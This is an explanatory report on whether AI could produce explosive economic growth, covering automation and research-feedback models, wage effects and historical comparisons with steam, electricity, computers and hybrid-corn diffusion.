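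AI may differ most from earlier machines in its effect on research. Coey doubts that the historical research response will hold, because AI can help scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments. If the response were one half instead of one third, Φ in the private-business version of the model would rise from 0.95 to 1.43, well into the explosive range. The model also has only one stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI systems that specifically improve AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which advances in one field of research help others. In that model, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

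## Growth when machines can replace all labour

Tasks that still require people limit growth because the number of people who can do them rises slowly. If machines could do every task, including building more machines, that limit would disappear. Standard growth models then allow growth of 30 percent a year or more, depending on how much the machines cost, how long they take to build and how much they speed up research.

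### Why labour normally limits growth

An economy can turn part of its output into more machines, but not into more workers. Suppose a 1 percent larger capital stock raises output by 0.4 percent. If firms double their machines, buildings and software but employ the same number of people, output rises by only 32 percent. Extra equipment adds less without extra workers to use it, so a builder who already has an excavator gains little from a second.

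How fast the capital stock grows depends on three numbers:

growth = investment rate / capital-output ratio − depreciation rate

The investment rate is the share of output that goes into new capital. The capital-output ratio is the value of the capital stock divided by a year's output, and the depreciation rate is the share of capital that wears out each year. With an investment rate of 20 percent, a capital-output ratio of 2.5 and a depreciation rate of 5 percent, capital grows by 20/2.5 − 5, or 3 percent a year. If the workforce and technology stay the same, output grows more slowly than capital, so the capital-output ratio rises. When it reaches 4, all investment goes into replacing worn-out capital, and growth stops.

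If a machine can do everything a worker does, doubling the number of machines also doubles the effective workforce. Output doubles too, so the ratio of capital to output stays the same, and growth can continue at the same rate without new ideas. The rate depends on how much capital it takes to produce a given output, as the table shows for depreciation of 5 percent.

| Capital needed to produce $100,000 a year | Capital-output ratio | Growth at 20% investment | Growth at 40% investment |
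|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 2.5 | 3% | 11% |
| $100,000 | 1 | 15% | 35% |
| $50,000 | 0.5 | 35% | 75% |

An economy growing at 35 percent a year doubles its output every 2.3 years. But a fully automated economy would grow at only 3 percent a year if its machines were expensive, so explosive growth requires machines that are cheap as well as capable.

Trammell and Korinek (2023) review many models of this kind in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and find that, under almost any standard assumptions, machines able to replicate themselves would greatly raise growth and push the labour share towards zero. If the machines also keep improving, growth speeds up, so their number might double in one year and triple in the next.

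Full automation could arrive even if machines never got cheaper, as long as machines that can replace workers are possible at some price and wages keep rising. If wages grow 2 percent a year, a machine that costs eight times as much as the worker it could replace becomes worthwhile after wages double three times, which takes about 105 years. Trammell and Korinek trace this argument to a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson.

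### Building time, saving and natural resources

The 5 percent depreciation rate suits an economy with many long-lived buildings. If machine workers last only five years, depreciation is closer to 20 percent, and growth at a ratio of 0.5 falls from 35 to 20 percent. At a ratio of 2.5, investment of 20 percent could not replace the machines that wear out.

The formula also assumes that capital bought this year is at work next year. An extra year's delay cuts growth from 35 percent to 27 percent, and three extra years cut it to 19 percent. Long delays are common for large projects. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, contrasts computing power, which doubles every few years, with the US railway network, where doubling the track would require extensive planning and slow permits. Regulation can lengthen these delays. It can also keep a human weak link in place however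 capable the machines are, as a law requiring a doctor to approve every prescription would.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers' savings finance part of today's investment and shrink if automation reduces workers' income. They define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of capital and AI workers can pay for all further automation. Suppose output is 100, automation requires investment of 20, and the owners of machines save 30 percent of their income. If the owners receive 50, they save 15 and workers must supply the other 5. Once the owners receive 67, they can finance all the investment themselves. Owners of capital tend to save a larger share of their income than workers do, so the investment rate may well rise during automation.

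Land and raw materials are harder to expand. Trammell and Korinek follow Hanson in assuming that natural resources keep a fixed share of income. With a constant number of people, long-run growth is then:

growth = TFP growth / (1 − capital share)

With TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year and a capital share of 33 percent, growth is 1.8 percent. If machines replace all labour and natural resources receive 5 percent of income, the capital share rises to 95 percent and growth to 24 percent. Natural resources currently earn less than 5 percent, and their share is not rising much.

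The calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between natural resources and everything else. Below 1, a shortage of resources would eventually stop growth, but this could take a long time. Human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth in sunlight. If it grew as fast as output, at 35 percent a year, it would take at least 28 years to match that sunlight. Physical limits therefore rule out centuries of explosive growth, but not a few decades of it. Power lines and mines could become scarce much sooner, because their supply depends on how fast companies can build them.

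### When machines do the research

Growth economists usually describe research with an equation of this form:

new ideas per year = ν × R^λ × A^φ

R is research effort, A is the stock of ideas, and ν (nu) is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. If φ (phi) is below 1, each further percentage gain in the stock of ideas takes more research than the last. The research response, which Jones and Tonetti set at one third, equals λ/(1 − φ).

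The value of one third comes from a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues, which found that ideas are getting harder to find. At that value, research effort must rise eightfold each time the stock of ideas doubles to stop the growth of ideas from slowing. The number of human researchers cannot grow that fast for long.

Machine researchers could keep growth from slowing if the economy grew fast enough to pay for them. Suppose machines do all the research but production still needs people. When the stock of ideas doubles, output doubles, and the economy can afford twice as many machine researchers. With a research response of one third, it needs eight times as many to keep growing at the same rate, so growth still slows. Growth accelerates only if the response is above 1. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with a response of one third, automating research raises long-run technology growth only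 from a third of the population's growth rate to half of it.

They also give reasons why the response could be higher for machines. Ekerdt and Wu argue that as more people became researchers, their average ability fell, which makes research look less productive than it is. A company could avoid this problem by running many copies of its best AI system. Estimates for individual technologies are higher still.

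| Field | Research response | Rise in effort needed when ideas double |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, Bloom and colleagues | 1/3 | 8 times |
| Whole economy, Ekerdt and Wu | 3/5 | 3.2 times |
| Break-even for automated research | 1 | 2 times |
| AI software | above 1 | less than 2 times |
| Semiconductors | 5 | 1.15 times |

The semiconductor figure assumes that chip designers gained nothing from progress in other industries, so it is probably too high. The software estimate comes from Eth and Davidson's review of how quickly the computing needed for a given AI task has fallen. The estimate also leaves out contributions from outside the field.

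Automating part of production makes acceleration easier, because machines then contribute to output as well as to research. If the elasticity of substitution in production is 1, a condition in Trammell and Korinek's review implies that growth explodes when the research response exceeds 1 minus the capital share. The capital share must therefore exceed two thirds if the response is one third, but only 40 percent if the response is three fifths. The capital share in US business is already above 40 percent, although machines would still have to do all the research. If the elasticity is below 1, the tasks that humans still do would slow the acceleration.

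*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the feedback between research fields with a second loop, in which higher output funds more research. In its simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. This result depends heavily on the full automation of software research, which nobody has yet achieved.

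Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that three feedback loops involving AI alone could sustain accelerating progress. The estimates are about 50 percent for better software by itself, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for greater chip production. They assume AI has already taken over AI research, so they give little indication of when explosive growth would start.

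Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that infinite growth requires the time between generations of AI to shrink towards zero. If each generation takes six months, only 20 fit into ten years, and capability stays finite however large each improvement is. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into one year. Training runs, experiments and chip factories all take time, so generation times can't keep halving for long. Growth can still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite.

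### How far research can speed up

Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues from similar trends that AI able to replace researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in under a decade. It puts the growth of human research effort at less than 5 percent a year.

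Adding researchers speeds up only the tasks they can do. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the weak-link model to research, with σ at 0.5 and machines accounting for a third of research spending. Even if those machines became infinitely productive, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. If AI did only half of the machines' work, because the rest needed instruments such as microscopes and telescopes, research would go 1.44 times as fast. The gains become much larger when AI also takes over tasks from human researchers.

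| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed of research |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires machines to take over a little more than half of human research tasks. If they took over 60 percent, they would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, and at 80 percent about ten times. The value of σ comes from a study that compared teams of researchers with different abilities across hundreds of fields. The study provides direct evidence that research has weak links, but only for human teams.

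Benjamin Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work. Gains would be smaller in drug development and particle physics, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. Sectors that improve slowly also limit the benefit to the wider economy, since cheaper software does little for someone who needs a new hip. Smaller gains would still matter over time. If TFP growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

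*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies a similar limit to AI research itself. With unlimited computing power, automating a share α of research tasks multiplies human research capacity by at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)). At σ = 0.5, automating half the tasks allows a fourfold gain, and automating 90 percent allows a hundredfold gain. For research capacity to keep growing, AI must therefore keep learning new tasks. It must also need less computing power to run, because a very capable system that uses a whole data centre can't do the work of many researchers.

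### Evidence from AI companies

According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that develop them and are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years. The paper describes the evidence that this could set off an intelligence explosion as preliminary.

If writing code made up 30 percent of research work and AI did it for free, research output would rise by 43 percent, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5. Output would roughly double if the programmers moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well.

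In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

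Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, sounded more optimistic in an interview published on 29 November. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reports in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may describe different periods or different kinds of gain. The October report is stronger evidence because it rests on measurements, but even a real speed-up could be hard to detect in an index over a few weeks.

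### Forecasts and early signs

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weighed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should yet be highly confident of it. Besiroglu's later start-up, Mechanize, would profit from such automation.

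*GATE* (2025), a model built by Epoch AI, links the computing power that goes into AI to the tasks AI can do, and those tasks to output, investment and research. It includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly, which the simple growth formula leaves out. Users can enter their own assumptions and compare the results, for example using two estimates of the computing AI needs that differ by a factor of a thousand. They still have to judge which assumption is right, because the model only calculates what follows from each one.

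In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus tested US data for early signs of explosive growth, such as accelerating productivity and a rising capital share, and concluded that a singularity was not near. The labour share has since fallen to a record low, as the models predict, though many other things can lower it. Information technology's falling share of income in Jones and Tonetti's data points the other way. Such tests can detect gradual change but would give little warning if AI crossed a threshold quickly, because past data come from an economy in which machines could not replace most workers.

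### What a worker is worth when computing can do the same job

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what people would earn in the long run if computers, with robots where necessary, could do all work. He assumes that every task can be done with a finite amount of computing and that the supply of computing keeps growing without limit.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Essential work, which the paper calls bottleneck work, must expand for the economy to keep growing, or else become infinitely valuable. Likely examples are producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, can stay at the same level without holding back growth or becoming extremely expensive. In the long run, machines do every kind of essential work, although people may do some of it alongside them, and some supplementary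 work may remain entirely human.

Pay then depends on computing costs. Suppose it costs $12 to rent the computing and robot time needed to replace an electrician for an hour. A firm will not pay her more than that, since it could rent the machines instead. Competition between firms stops her pay from falling below $12, because hiring her for an hour frees $12 worth of machine time for other work. A potter whose work would cost $40 an hour to replicate might earn $25, but cannot earn more than $40, because above that firms would automate pottery too.

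Total output keeps growing with the supply of computing while wages stay at these levels, so the labour share falls towards zero. In Restrepo's model, the labour share can't exceed the computing needed to replicate all workers divided by the sum of that amount and all the computing that machines do.

The world has about 3.5 billion workers, 350 times Trammell and Korinek's estimate of 10 million virtual researchers. If computing kept doubling every ten months and software matched the brain's efficiency, machines would equal the whole human workforce after about seven years. The labour share could then be at most 50 percent, and it would fall to 1 percent or less about five and a half years later. If a brain does a thousand times more computing than Trammell and Korinek assume, both dates would be only about eight years later.

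Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that computing can keep growing at such rates. Annual improvement in ordinary processors fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. If the price of a given amount of computing stopped falling, seven years of doubling from early 2026 would require Nvidia's annual sales to rise about 340-fold, from a little over $200 billion to more than $70 trillion, which is well over half of what the world economy now produces. Better software could make up for part of the slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, improved algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in the computing used to train language models, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware.

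Automation may also remain unprofitable long after it becomes possible. Thompson and colleagues cite the computer-vision study that Acemoglu used, which estimates that people would still be cheaper than machines for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year.

Restrepo's results on science depend on how fast computing grows. If ideas are as hard to find as Bloom and colleagues estimate and computing grows 20 percent a year, output grows about 27 percent a year when machines do research as well as production. Growth stays finite because the model fixes the growth rate of computing in advance. If higher output paid for more and more chips, as in Trammell and Korinek's models, growth could keep accelerating.

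### Physical work and human company

Replacing a plumber may take much more computing than replacing an accountant. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) adds this difference to Restrepo's model. If machines can never do some essential physical task, workers can keep a constant share of income even as the economy grows without limit.

In Bara's numerical example, physical work needs ten million times as much computing as cognitive work. Machines take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92, and the labour share stays near 50 percent in between. But Bara assumes that computing grows by only 22 percent a year. If it doubled every ten months, machines would take over physical work after about 22 years. The example also sets the whole world's AI computing against about half a million workers, so it can help explain why physical work is automated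 later but can't be used to predict when.

People may also prefer human workers for some things. Restrepo argues that enough computing can make up for the lack of a human touch, since few parents would refuse the world's best automated medical care for a sick child. Thompson and colleagues give sport as a counterexample, because spectators pay to see human effort. Trammell and Korinek note that people still spend money on horses and sailing boats, long after engines replaced them in most uses. Demand for human work could support many jobs, but the demand for horses has not made them important to growth.

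### Whether wages would rise or fall

Restrepo shows that workers as a group would earn more than in an economy with no such AI. If a small group left to live and produce as people did before, its members could still earn their old wages, so a competitive economy with AI must pay them at least that much. Thompson and colleagues object that this compares full automation with none, while people today would be moving from partial to full automation. A worker whose high pay depends on skills that machines don't yet have could lose a great deal in that move.

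Wages also depend on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, firms automate tasks gradually as computing becomes cheap enough, and wages change smoothly. If computing is plentiful and software is the obstacle, firms can automate a task as soon as the software works. In Restrepo's model, workers then suffer a sudden pay cut when machines take over the last task that only they could do.

Machines can also lower wages by drawing investment away from the equipment people use. If robots become a very good investment, a construction company may buy them instead of new excavators for its human crews. Those crews then have worse equipment and produce less. In Trammell and Korinek's version, wages rise only if the technology that people use improves fast enough to offset this loss. If machines and people are good but imperfect substitutes, however, wages can rise quickly, because whatever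 work people still do becomes more valuable as machines multiply.

Barnett is more pessimistic, estimating a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to survive, within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. People could still live well on dividends or government payments. Barnett accepts the usual reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, but points out that this guarantees only that trade benefits both sides. It sets no lower limit on wages, so a person could have a job and still not earn enough to buy food.

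Barnett's argument relies on AI workers multiplying faster than the things they need. Suppose labour earns 60 percent of income and capital 40 percent, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. If AI multiplies the workforce by ten while factories and tools stay the same, wages fall by 60 percent, so a $30 hourly wage becomes $12. If factories and tools also increase tenfold and a fixed supply of land earns 5 percent of income, wages fall by only 11 percent, which a 12 percent rise in productivity would offset.

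In the long run, Barnett expects technological progress to run into physical limits while land and energy stay scarce. If land's share of income stayed at 5 percent, its scarcity would barely affect wages. Labour and capital would both have to grow by a 30-digit factor to cut a $30 wage to $1. The long-run forecast therefore depends on land and energy taking a much larger share of income as they become scarce, which happens when the elasticity is below 1. The danger within 20 years comes mainly from the other case, in which companies can copy AI workers much faster than they can build factories, power stations and railways.

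## Steam, electricity and computers in the growth record

Forecasts of explosive growth assume that AI will do something no earlier machine has done. Steam, electricity and computers each changed how people work, and economists have measured how much each added to growth and how long it took. They class all three as general-purpose technologies, and many now apply the label to AI.

### What counts as a general-purpose technology

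Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea of a general-purpose technology in a 1995 paper. Such a technology has three features: most industries use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions among its users. The electric motor had the third feature because, besides saving energy, it let engineers design better factories.

| | Used in most industries | Keeps improving | Prompts further inventions |
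|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Partly: mining and cotton still used almost half of it in 1870 | Yes: power cost a British mill 80% less in 1910 than in 1830 | Yes: railways, steamships |
| Electricity | Yes | Yes: from single generators to regional grids | Yes: household appliances, computers |
| Computers | Yes | Yes: faster and cheaper chips | Yes: the internet, social media |
| Railways | Only for transport, which most industries need | Yes: faster trains, heavier loads | Yes: refrigerated wagons, mail-order shopping |

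Railways are a doubtful case of a general purpose technology because they do only one thing. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, offer two definitions, one that requires many uses and one that requires only wide use. They prefer the second, which includes railways, the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship.

The economic historian Alexander Field finds the category of general-purpose technologies too loose. He notes that the cotton gin had one purpose and large effects, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and added almost nothing to productivity. He also doubts that steam, electricity and computers have enough in common to justify a shared label. Bekar and colleagues reply with a stricter list of six features, including a lack of close substitutes. That requirement excludes the pen, but it fits railways badly,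 since canals could carry much of the same freight.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, shared some of Field's unease. Other researchers' lists of general purpose technologies had grown to include lasers, the factory system and chemical engineering, and David and Wright doubted that history was long enough for so many separate revolutions.

Some economists also require a general-purpose technology to have a large, lasting effect on the economy. Under that definition, it would be circular to argue that AI will raise growth because it is a general-purpose technology, so the three features are a better test.

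### Steam in Britain

Nicholas Crafts, a British economic historian, estimated what steam added to the growth of output per worker. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, uses a version of the growth accounting that separates TFP from capital and labour:

contribution = (share of income × growth of capital per worker) + (share of output × TFP growth)

Every term refers to the technology alone. Between 1850 and 1870, British railways' profits were 2.1 percent of national income and railway capital per worker grew 5.9 percent a year, which contributed 0.12 percentage points a year to growth. Railway output was 4.0 percent of GDP and railway TFP grew 3.5 percent a year, which contributed another 0.14 points, for a total of 0.26. Crafts counts this total as part of steam's contribution because railways ran entirely on steam engines.

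| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam had its largest effect on growth 80 to 100 years after James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. In 1830 steam engines still supplied no more power than water wheels, which remained cheaper for many users. Textile mills paid as much per steam horsepower in 1830 as in 1800, but the cost fell by about 60 percent by 1870 as engineers learned to build boilers that could safely hold high-pressure steam. The high cost of steam power slowed its adoption, which is enough to explain most of the delay.

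These figures leave out spillovers, the gains in other industries that steam made possible but its owners received no payment for. Crafts thinks they were small before 1850, because inventors had designed the famous textile machines of the eighteenth century for other sources of power. Even if steam caused all the TFP growth in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860, it would add only 0.22 percentage points a year.

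### Fogel's social savings

Growth accounting measures what people gained from the machines they bought. It does not subtract what they could have gained by spending the money on something else. In the 1960s the American economic historian Robert Fogel made that comparison for US railways, using what economists call social savings:

social saving = quantity × (cost with the next-best technology − cost with the new one)

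Suppose a country sends 10 million tonnes of grain by rail each year at $5 a tonne, and canal boats would have charged $7. The social saving is $20 million, although the railways earn $50 million. If national income is $2 billion, the country would be 1 percent poorer without railways.

Even $20 million is slightly too high, because farmers would ship less grain at the higher price. If they shipped only 8 million tonnes, they would lose $16 million on those and roughly $2 million on the grain they didn't ship. The saving would shrink further if canal companies, without competition from railways, had dug better canals. But the method leaves out businesses that only fast, cheap transport makes possible, and such spillovers supposedly distinguish general-purpose technologies from others.

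Fogel concluded that "no single innovation was vital for economic growth in the nineteenth century", as Crafts (2001) notes in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*. The historian G. N. von Tunzelmann applied Fogel's approach to Watt's steam engine and found that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower without it.

Crafts also uses social savings to compare newer steam engines with older ones. In constant prices, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. With 9.66 million horsepower in use, the saving was about £38 million, or 1.8 percent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, this is 0.05 percentage points of TFP growth a year, which the table includes in its figure for stationary engines.

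Estimates of the market for AI that start from wages assume that the alternative to AI is a person, when it is often older software. If an accountant charges $300 for a simple tax return and an ordinary computer program does it for $20, an AI system that does it for $1 saves $19 rather than $299.

### Electricity in American factories

The best-known account of electricity's slow start is "The Dynamo and the Computer", a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. According to Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light around 1900, two decades after Thomas Edison's first power stations, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power. Both shares took until the 1920s to reach about half.

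Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes what had to change inside the factory. A steam engine turned long iron or steel shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop a whole floor. Factories replaced this system in three stages:

- At first, owners simply put an electric motor in place of the steam engine. In one Connecticut mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts.
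- In *group drive*, each group of machines had its own motor and a shorter shaft.
- In *unit drive*, every machine had its own motor, and the shafts disappeared.

Unit drive enabled the largest gains. Without heavy shafts to support, factories could be lighter and have a single storey. Managers could arrange machines in the order of production and repair one department without stopping the others. But few owners would scrap a working steam-powered plant to get these benefits, so unit drive spread mainly when firms built new factories in the 1920s.

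According to David and Wright, manufacturing TFP grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, after growing by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades. Growth rose in 13 of 14 industry groups. They credit both electrification and a shortage of workers. War and new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. That gave firms a strong reason to reorganise and keep experienced staff.

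Crafts puts electricity's contribution to US growth at 0.56 percentage points a year from 1899 to 1929 and 0.98 points in the 1920s, nearly half of all growth in output per person in that decade. But about 0.7 of the 0.98 points are spillovers, which Crafts takes from David and Wright's comparison of industries that adopted unit drive to different extents. Fast-growing industries build more new factories, and so install more unit drive, even if something else is causing their growth. The comparison may therefore overstate electricity's effect. Without spillovers, the figure for the 1920s is about 0.3 points.

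### The computer boom

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth then rose sharply in a boom that economists usually date from 1995 to 2004. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated how much of productivity growth up to 2001 was due to information technology. The table uses their estimates, as reported in Crafts's 2003 paper.

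| Percentage points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| From firms using more information technology | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| From higher productivity in making it | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| From everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Information technology accounts for the whole acceleration of the late 1990s, since the contribution of everything else barely changed. Studies differ on the size of the effect, and Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, who used a broader measure of income, found a contribution of about 1.07 percentage points a year for 1995 to 1998.

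Between 1974 and 1990, computers, software and telecommunications equipment were already adding 0.68 percentage points a year to growth, more than steam did in any period. Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected even more. Part of the gap with steam comes from better statistics, which adjust computer prices for rising quality. Without that adjustment, computing's early contribution would be nearly 0.2 points lower, still well above steam's and close to electricity's between 1899 and 1929.

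The boom also ended. Growth slowed again after about 2004, although computers kept improving and the internet kept spreading.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer another explanation for disappointing early statistics. Wladawsky-Berger (2019) quotes their argument that general-purpose technologies require large investments in intangible assets, which official statistics often miss. These assets include retrained staff, new procedures and reorganised data. Measured productivity falls while firms build them and rises when firms start to use them, so its graph looks like a J.

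Suppose a company has 100 employees who produce $10 million of goods a year. It buys an AI system, and ten employees stop producing goods for three years to redesign the company's work around it.

- During those years, the company sells $9 million of goods, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. If the redesign is worth $1 million a year, true output hasn't changed.
- In the fourth year, all 100 employees return to normal work and sales reach $11.5 million. Measured productivity is now 15 percent higher than at the start.
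- Part of that gain is a return on the $3 million of hidden assets. If they must earn 20 percent a year to cover profit and wear, they account for $0.6 million of the extra $1.5 million.

The statistics therefore understate productivity at first and later overstate it.

All three technologies required some reorganisation. The IMF (2025) cites moving workers into factories for steam, rebuilding production lines for electricity, and changing office work for computers. Electricity fits the J-curve best, because architects and engineers had to work out the new factory designs one site at a time. The theory is least needed to explain steam's small effect on the growth statistics, since engines were too expensive and too rare to affect them much.

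Falling productivity is weak evidence that a boom is coming. If the redesign in the example had failed, measured productivity would have fallen by the same 10 percent and then returned to its earlier level. To tell a successful redesign from a failed one, economists need separate evidence that firms are building something valuable, such as stock-market values far above the cost of their buildings and equipment.

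### Two readings of steady growth

Jones considers two explanations for why US growth stayed near 2 percent a year through electrification and the computer age. One is that each technology added to growth as it spread, but its contribution faded as the next took over, so none raised the long-run rate. The other is that growth would have slowed without these technologies, because new ideas keep getting harder to find.

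The growth accounts seem to support the second reading, but they don't show what would have happened without computers. Subtracting information technology's contribution leaves growth in output per hour of only 0.64 percent a year between 1996 and 2001. Without computers, though, firms would have bought other equipment and engineers would have worked on other inventions. Settling the matter would require a social-savings estimate for computers, and it is much harder to work out what people would have used instead of computers than to estimate the cost of shipping goods by canal instead of rail.

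If AI is like earlier technologies, both readings imply growth of about 2 percent. Without AI, growth would continue at the same rate on the first reading but decline on the second. AI could therefore be worth a great deal even if the growth rate never rises.

The steady trend is weaker evidence against faster growth than it appears, because it begins after Britain had industrialised. Crafts's figures show British TFP growth rising from zero in 1760–80 to 0.75 percent a year in 1831–73, and GDP growth rising from 0.6 to 2.4 percent. A lasting acceleration has therefore happened before, though it took most of a century and steam was only one of its causes.

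The blog Conversable Economist quotes Jones's point that many technologies before AI automated some of the work of producing ideas, for example through better scientific instruments, and that the growth rate still didn't change. None of them, however, could take over most of a researcher's tasks.

### Whether AI fits the definition

AI clearly keeps improving, and firms in almost every industry have some use for it. But it is not yet pervasive in the way electricity is. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people used AI for 1.4 percent of work in mid-2026. Inventions that depend on AI, such as software agents, have begun to appear, but it is too early to know how many will matter. AI therefore already meets one of the three conditions and will probably meet the others. Such uncertainty is normal at an early stage. In Bekar and colleagues' view, the computer was clearly not a general-purpose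 technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, with no exact date at which it became one.

One could also treat AI as the latest stage of computing. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, suggests that it may be a separate general-purpose technology but expects its full effect to take time. If AI is a stage of computing, that effect might come sooner, because firms have already done some of the slow preparatory work by building the networks and digital records it needs.

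Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* whether AI will resemble the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The dynamo kept prompting new products and new ways of working, and the microscope improved research itself. The last two kinds of technology affect growth for longer. AI might have all three effects, and how much it helps research matters most for the explosive-growth models.

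Classifying AI as a general-purpose technology does not show how much it will raise growth. Lasers meet all six of Bekar and colleagues' conditions for such a technology, yet they caused no visible disruption because they fitted easily into existing shops, hospitals and factories. Nor does the label imply a slump followed by a boom. That pattern was inevitable only in the early mathematical models, which economists had designed to produce it. Hindsight also creates bias, because people remember the technologies that succeeded. Hydrogen fuel cells had many features of a general-purpose technology but never became efficient enough to spread.

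The delay between a technology's introduction and its main effect on growth has varied. Steam took at least 80 years and electricity about 40. Computers took roughly 25 years counting from the first microprocessors, or 50 from the first electronic computers. Three cases with such uncertain starting dates are not enough to show that delays are getting shorter. Using them to estimate when AI will have its main effect also requires choosing a starting date for AI.

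The label is more useful as a warning about estimates that add up savings on today's tasks. In 1900, an economist could have calculated how much coal a factory would save by replacing its steam engine with an electric motor. That calculation would have left out the gains from single-storey factories, which few owners had yet built.

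## How fast firms adopt a new technology

Whether AI spreads as slowly as electric motors did depends on what makes firms switch, and economists have studied that question since the 1950s.

### Hybrid corn and the S-curve

Hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing different strains of maize, yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary seed. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, asked why some parts of the United States switched to it much earlier and faster than others. Almost everywhere, the hybrid share of corn acreage rose slowly at first, fastest around the midpoint and slowly again towards the end. This S-shaped path fits a logistic curve:

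share = ceiling / (1 + e^(−slope × years since the midpoint))

The curve explained more than 90 percent of the variation in every one of the 132 districts that Griliches studied, according to Stokey (2020), in *Technology Diffusion*. In a later article, Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, traced the differences between districts largely to profit:

- *Start.* Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and seed companies went first to the places where they expected to sell most. Parts of Iowa had planted 10 percent of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, parts of Alabama only after 1948.
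- *Slope.* Farmers with high yields and large cornfields gained more bushels from the same percentage improvement, and they switched faster. With a slope of 1, the share rises from 12 to 88 percent in four years. With a slope of 0.5, it takes eight.
- *Ceiling.* By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt, but only 30 to 60 percent in the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where yields were low and unreliable.

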